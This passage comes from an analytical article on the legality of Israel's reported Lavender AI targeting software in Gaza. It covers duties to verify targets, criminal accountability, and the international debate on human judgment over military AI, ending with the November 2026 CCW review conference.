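Wolf agrees that the whole process counts, but takes the stricter view that the duty to do everything feasible applies at every stage, including the choice of software, the features it uses and the final location of the target, because careless work at one stage could undo careful work at another. Wolf's example is an army that gathers good evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they bomb a similar civilian factory instead. By the same logic, testing a sample of Lavender's choices was a precaution when the army chose its method, but it did not replace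 feasible checks on each man.

Israel's official view is also that, under the law, commanders are judged by what they knew when they decided, not by what investigators learned later. This is correct, and it protects a commander who relied in good faith on a file that turned out to be wrong. But commanders also have a duty to make sure their information is good. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor wrote, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". A commander who knew that staff checked only for a male voice could not claim to have relied on a proper identification.

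In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, acknowledged that Israel has military lawyers, a military justice system and rules meant to keep it within the law. But he thought overreliance on the software had given the devastation a veneer of rationality. The IDF's rules, as the IDF describes them, would satisfy the duty to verify. The legal dispute is mostly about whether officers followed them in October 2023.

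Critics also lack this evidence. Human Rights Watch found that Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war if they acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. But it could not document when and where the forces used the tools, or what other intelligence they used alongside them. Andersin warns that the reports are hard to verify, and Wiese and Langer decline to give a final assessment of any particular attack.

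### Why a hasty procedure does not prove a crime

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Wiese and Langer explain that Israel is responsible for everything its armed forces do, would owe compensation for breaches, and could not avoid this by blaming the software. They reject the idea of a "responsibility gap" because people decided how to train the system, how to use it and how much to check. If officers gave up control over the system, that decision could itself be a violation.

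Wiese and Langer assign duties to people at three levels.

| Person | Duty | Reported conduct that may breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Choose training data and safeguards that reflect the law | Labelling civil defence workers as Hamas operatives |
| Commander | Supervise the process and make sure operators obey the law | Giving sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists |
| Operator | Do everything feasible to verify each target | Checking only that the person was male |

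Breaching one of these duties is not automatically a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, but it contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. A prosecutor would have to identify a particular strike, show that its target was a civilian, and prove what the accused knew and intended. If B. approved a man as a target after 20 seconds and the man was a Hamas fighter, the check may have been unlawful, but B. did not direct an attack at a civilian.

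According to *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability*, the results of a strike can raise suspicion but rarely, if ever, prove guilt, because both the laws of war and criminal law are concerned with the decision to attack. A court has to ask what the individual judged, given everything known at the time. The destruction of a house full of civilians could result from a crime, a reasonable mistake or a lawful attack on somebody inside.

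Much would depend on how a court treated recklessness. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. Its judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully", but that prosecutors must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. That would be difficult to show if a system with a reported accuracy of 90% had marked the victim as a target. The ICC's usual standard is stricter, requiring that the accused intend the result or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

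An officer who approved many names could be almost certain of approving an attack on a civilian that day, even while believing that each man was probably a militant. If each of 50 men independently had a 10% chance of being a civilian, the chance that at least one was a civilian would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Criminal trials usually concern a particular attack, so it is unclear whether a court would accept this general knowledge as proof of intent. Elliott takes a stricter view, writing that killing someone solely because a crude model had marked him would be "reckless and undeniably criminal".

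Commanders are directly responsible for crimes they order. They can also be responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This second kind of responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If B. lacked criminal intent because he trusted a list his superiors had approved, prosecutors would have to rely on the superiors' own decisions. The most important evidence would be the order adopting the lists, if it exists, and whatever the people who issued it had read about Lavender's mistakes.

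Disproportionate attacks would be similarly hard to prosecute. The ICC's statute covers attacks that a person knows will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm, but lists this crime only for international armed conflicts. A prosecutor would have to show that the war was international and that the accused knew the harm would be excessive, rather than merely failing to think about it. If an officer applied a fixed limit without weighing anything, a breach of the proportionality rule might be clearer than a crime under the statute.

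### What courts and UN bodies have found

In November 2024, the UN Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices, which is made up of member states, concluded that Israel had used AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. It said this practice, combined with the use of heavy bombs, showed disregard for the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The committee is not a court, and because Israel does not cooperate with it, it reached its conclusion without access to Israeli targeting files. Its finding gives the criticism a UN body's support but adds little new evidence about how long officers spent reviewing each name.

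In the same month, the ICC issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges' public summary mainly concerns the starvation of civilians and the obstruction of aid. They also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the material they had received supported that finding for only two incidents. The summary does not mention Lavender or the checking of targets.

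## How were the reports used in debates on human judgment in military AI?

UN officials, human rights groups and campaigners cited the Gaza reports as evidence that a person's approval can add very little to a machine's recommendation. But the main rules on human judgment concern weapons, while the six officers described software that recommended people as targets for others to approve and bomb. By December 2026, the UN weapons talks had not agreed on a binding rule for either weapons or this kind of software.

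### Rules written for weapons

The best-known national rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may point out possible ones. The directive therefore applies to a missile launcher that highlights vehicles on its operator's screen, but not obviously to an intelligence database that supplies names to an air force, because the database is not part of any particular weapon.

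Even if the directive applied, it would require little of someone in B.'s position. The design must allow judgment, and according to the officers, B. was free to open a man's file but didn't have to. American officials have also described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that depends on the weapon and the situation.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a report listing what an agreement on autonomous weapons could contain. Nearly 130 countries accepted the report, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the report's description of such a weapon in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). To fit it, a weapon must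 be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Lavender, as the officers described it, falls outside the category because it could not attack anyone. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that only a system's capability counts, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A weapon that can attack without an officer's approval therefore stays in the category even if an army has an officer approve each attack. The category excludes a program that can only make recommendations, even if the officer never refuses one.

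In den Bosch also explained that staff have chosen the target themselves if they pick out a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. Lavender reportedly divided the work in a similar way, since the army defined what counted as a Hamas operative and the software picked out individuals. If an army connected such a program to drones that could find and kill the people on its list unaided, the combination would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

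Sari thinks the wording could cover even more. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which would have left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text refers to components "operating together". Sari argues that a sensor or an analysis program might now count as a component merely because it can feed a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review the program's legality, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Under either reading, the text does not cover a program whose recommendations go only to people and piloted aircraft.

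Delegates also argued over the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recounts that the chair restored the word beside "select and engage" and added a clause to answer concerns that it would narrow the category of autonomous weapons. If the definition covered only weapons that identify their own targets, a drone that hunts people whom an analyst or another program has already identified might escape the rules.

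Voluntary agreements cover more kinds of software. A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, before the war, expressly includes decision support. Governments that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit of REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. The blueprint calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI but sets no standard for reviewing a target. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

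| Text | Legal force | Human role | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binds US forces | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Only as part of a weapon system |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Trained users who can judge when to rely on a system | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Voluntary | "Appropriate human involvement" | Yes, as a military use of AI |
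| UN expert group's report, 2026 | Not binding by itself | "Control and human judgment" | Possibly, if it works together with an autonomous weapon |

### Who cited the reports, and for what

Within days of Abraham's article, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets. He said that nobody should delegate any part of life-and-death decisions to "the cold calculation of algorithms". Because he objected to any use of software in such decisions, longer human checks of the targets would not have resolved his objection.

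Later in April 2024, a group of UN human rights experts named Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? and came closer to addressing the 20-second claim. They said that, if the reports proved true, the systems combined with "lowered human due diligence" would help explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. The condition was sensible because the officers' accounts were only days old. Seven months later, the UN Special Committee found minimal human oversight without attaching such a condition.

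In September 2024, Human Rights Watch proposed that nobody should base a targeting decision solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. It also called for impartial investigations. It had sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May and received no answer.

The rule is close to the IDF's own rule for Lavender, and B.'s check for a male voice might satisfy both. A rule would exclude the practice only if it required separate evidence that the man was a militant.

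The organisation's 2026 briefing for UN talks cited the 20-second checks, which is a fair use of B.'s testimony. One credible case is enough to show that a person can formally approve a target while adding almost nothing to the decision, but not to show how common the practice was. A reader who sees only the figure may assume it describes the army's usual final check before a bombing.

Some references to Gaza in the debate on autonomous weapons don't distinguish those weapons from AI systems that generate targets for human approval. In March 2026 a Reuters report carried by ThePrint listed Gaza among the wars that had raised concern about "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said in November that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Campaigners have good reason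 to connect the two, because if an officer approves every target, the system's output determines in practice who is attacked. But a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied to Lavender.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, so critics and regulators should name the system they mean. They discuss decision support separately from autonomous weapons, and within decision support they distinguish processing intelligence from nominating targets. This second distinction is useful for Gaza because the IDF describes Lavender as a tool for processing intelligence, while the officers describe it as one that nominates targets.

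The reports' influence on governments is harder to trace. When the CCW expert group debated its human-judgment paragraphs in its last session, Panama, Singapore, Bangladesh, Britain, Canada and the ICRC spoke without mentioning Gaza. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) deals only with autonomous weapons, though the ICRC has said elsewhere that decision support should help people make judgments about the use of force, not replace them. Diplomats may have had Gaza in mind, but they had been discussing human control for a decade before the Lavender reports appeared.

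### "Control and human judgment"

The Geneva text does not cover Lavender, but the argument over its wording shows how far governments disagree about what human judgment requires. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the adopted report has "control and human judgment". Several governments cared a great deal about this seemingly trivial change.

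Israel's delegate said that "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records Israel's suggestion that people might instead exercise judgment when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission or decide to switch it on.

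Although the delegate was not talking about Lavender, the same reasoning would make the choice of its training data and cut-off score an exercise of human judgment. But nobody choosing a cut-off could have known that a particular man on the list had given his phone to his brother. Even if judgment at the design stage can reduce the number of mistakes, someone still has to find the rest.

Bangladesh had the opposite concern. The draft said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh's delegate warned that this should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". That resembles B.'s description of himself as a stamp of approval. Bangladesh also objected that phrases such as "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional.

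One proposal would have required people to retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate gave the best example of a case in which a person cannot do much: an air-defence system may face a threat that arrives within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. A rule strict enough to prevent someone from approving a strike on a man at home after a 20-second check could also forbid a ship to defend itself, unless the rule distinguished between the two situations, most obviously by whether waiting would put anyone in danger.

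Britain wanted the text to cover the whole life of a system. Its delegate said that focusing on responsibility at a single point could make the group overlook other forms of governance and control. That is a reasonable warning against judging the Israeli process by one officer's 20-second approval. It also supports asking about earlier stages, including who approved Lavender's lists and what evidence they had seen.

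The ICRC took a position between demanding constant control and appealing to the law in general terms. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. It wanted the accompanying measures, including limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, to be compulsory. Canada replied that the measures were not cumulative obligations. Even the ICRC noted that they contained no exact thresholds for area or time, so a minimum number of minutes for reviewing a target would have been unusually precise.

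Governments agreed on the report's wording but had quite different ideas of what it required. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. Austria welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

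### Extending the rules to decision support

One conclusion drawn from the Gaza reports is that rules requiring human judgment should apply to software that recommends targets, whether or not it is connected to a weapon. Otherwise, an army could avoid a treaty on autonomous weapons by keeping a person who approves targets in name only.

The CCW is an awkward place for such a rule because its member states limited the expert group's mandate to lethal autonomous weapons. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, report that the UN has added a new forum on military uses of AI in general. A rule on decision support would fit there more easily, although the forum also gives governments another place to talk without agreeing on anything binding.

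The main argument against a new treaty is that existing law already applies. Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States also opposed a new binding instrument. Supporters of a treaty, in den Bosch told Reuters, think new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not machines.

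The reply is somewhat persuasive in the case of Lavender, because the practice B. described would very probably have breached the existing duty to verify targets, and identifiable people adopted the lists and approved the names.

Existing law is less helpful for establishing whether an officer did enough, because what is "feasible" depends on circumstances that the army knows and outsiders usually don't. A more specific duty, such as finding one piece of evidence that did not come from the software, would be easier to check against a file or a computer log. Under such a duty, the reported change from two pieces of intelligence to one would have been either clearly a breach or clearly allowed. A new rule could therefore be worth having even if it banned nothing that is lawful now.

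A rule requiring review of decision-support software might also do harm if governments wrote it badly. Decision support includes programs that plan fuel deliveries or translate intercepted calls, and requiring the same review for all of them would waste time that analysts could spend on targets. Wood and colleagues' advice to name the system is sound here. A narrow rule could apply only when software labels a person or place as a target.

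### Defining an adequate review

Another conclusion is that armies will use these tools, so the review should be better. A clear recent statement on human review comes from outside the military. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined automated decisions and found that the mere presence of a human in the loop was "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The committee wanted a reviewer to have enough information and independence to reach a view that was not simply shaped by the system.

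In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view within the time available. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government, was writing in a personal capacity. Neither he nor the committee was setting rules for war, where secrecy and danger limit what a reviewer can do. Still, their conditions are a better test of B.'s work than the number of seconds. The table adds training, which the US-led declaration calls for, and a record of refusals, which would let investigators check the other conditions.

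| Condition | B.'s reported routine | A rule that would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | He had no duty to look at the intelligence behind a name | Show the reviewer the evidence and the date of each item |
| Independence | He saw the software's choice before making his own | Have an analyst assess the man without seeing that choice |
| Power to refuse | The army reportedly asked officers to treat a listing much like an order | Let any reviewer stop a target, and protect those who do |
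| Time | About 20 seconds for each name | Set the daily number of targets according to the reviewers available |
| Training | Unknown for B.; a later source described poorly trained soldiers in another unit | Teach reviewers the software's known mistakes and test them |
| Record of refusals | None published | Log each decision and the reason for it |

A minimum time is the simplest of these rules to write but probably the least useful by itself, since an officer could spend the extra minutes listening to the same voice. A cap on the number of targets would force commanders to add reviewers if they wanted a longer list. It would also restrict the army more than the other rules in a fast campaign, so governments are least likely to accept it.

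The UN text on autonomous weapons contains requirements that an army could also apply to decision-support systems. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft report called for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for systems whose workings people can trace and explain. The six officers mentioned only one sample check of Lavender, and a similar testing requirement would have obliged the Israeli army to repeat it as people in Gaza fled their homes and changed phones.

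Armies could settle some of this before they buy a system. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's list of events for the 2026 talks, includes a briefing on research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which describes procurement as the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together. A buyer could require software to show the evidence for each recommendation and record when a reviewer opened it. These requirements would be harder to impose on a tool like Lavender, which the army's own intelligence unit reportedly developed, but the unit's commander could still make them a condition of approval.

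The strongest objection to improving review is that the problem lay in commanders' instructions rather than in the reviewers. Most of the testimony suggests that commanders decided a male voice was enough to approve a target. If so, better-trained officers would have followed the same instruction. Rules for reviewers would help only if they also bound the people who set the pace and the required evidence. The records would then matter most, since they could show who had lowered the standard and when.

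Better review would also leave the limits on civilian deaths unchanged. Anyone who thinks those limits caused most of the killing has more reason to work on changing them than on changing B.'s routine.

### Banning software that nominates people

The most far-reaching conclusion is that software should not nominate people as targets at all. On this view, better checks would not fix the problem, because the software infers a person's legal status from that person's resemblance to others. Among critics of the Israeli systems, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak come closest to this position, demanding an immediate shutdown.

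The nearest proposal in the UN talks concerns autonomous weapons. The ICRC wanted to ban those that a person's presence or approach can trigger, and any others with a target profile that represents people. It wanted to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would address cases such as a civilian bus that an army uses to carry troops for a day. The bus may be a lawful target that day, but a weapon that recognises it could strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

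The bus example applies well to Gaza, because a man's membership in an armed group is not visible the way a tank's gun is, and it can change, so he may still be on a list after he has left the group. The ICRC also argues that an autonomous weapon may kill a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender. This reason applies less well, because a program that only recommends names does not release the weapon. The people who do could in principle notice a surrender, although they would be unlikely to see one inside a house at night.

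A ban would also need to define nomination. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product from the American company Palantir that combines satellite, radar and social media data. Palantir says users can have the program notify them when conditions they set are met. If an analyst asks for an alert whenever a known commander's phone is switched on, a person has chosen the target and the software has found him. If the analyst asks for everyone who has called that commander three times in a week, the software has produced a list of suspects. A ban would forbid an ordinary search if it covered both cases and would be easy to evade if it covered neither.

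Defenders reply that such tools can spare civilians. Russia claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that worries humanitarian lawyers, and the IDF says its own tools have made targeting more accurate. An army that used a score only to decide whom to investigate might find a militant it would otherwise have missed, or rule out a man whom a hasty analyst had suspected, and banning the score would also remove that benefit.

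The reply depends on how the army uses the extra accuracy. Software that makes each strike more precise can still lead to more civilian deaths if it also makes many more strikes possible. Without the names that Lavender reportedly supplied, the army might have bombed fewer homes or chosen them on worse evidence. The published evidence does not show which would have happened, so the Gaza reports do not settle whether a ban would have saved lives.

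### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

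By Thursday evening, the draft included alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled many delegates. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and that phrase. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

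The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. The member states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both accounts are consistent with Løvold's, in which the two countries weakened the text together during the week and Russia held out longest over the verb.

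Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view is easier to defend if the member states eventually choose a binding protocol, but any one of them can still veto it.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
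|---|---|
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | No mandate to negotiate one; the legal status of the planned instrument is undecided |
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons | In the expert group's report, without binding force |
| Human-judgment rules for decision support | In voluntary agreements only |
| A standard for reviewing targets that software recommends | No international agreement; endorsers of the US-led declaration promise to train users |
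| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Proposed by the ICRC; absent from the November mandate |
| A ban on software that nominates people | No international agreement |

Even the treaty that most governments wanted in Geneva would largely not have covered a program like Lavender. Supporters of the treaty could try to change that when the expert group resumes in 2027, for example by specifying which components "operating together" with a weapon the treaty covers. They would need Russia and the United States to agree. Løvold expects governments that want stronger rules to pursue them outside the CCW, where they could adopt a treaty without consensus. That treaty would not bind countries that stayed out.
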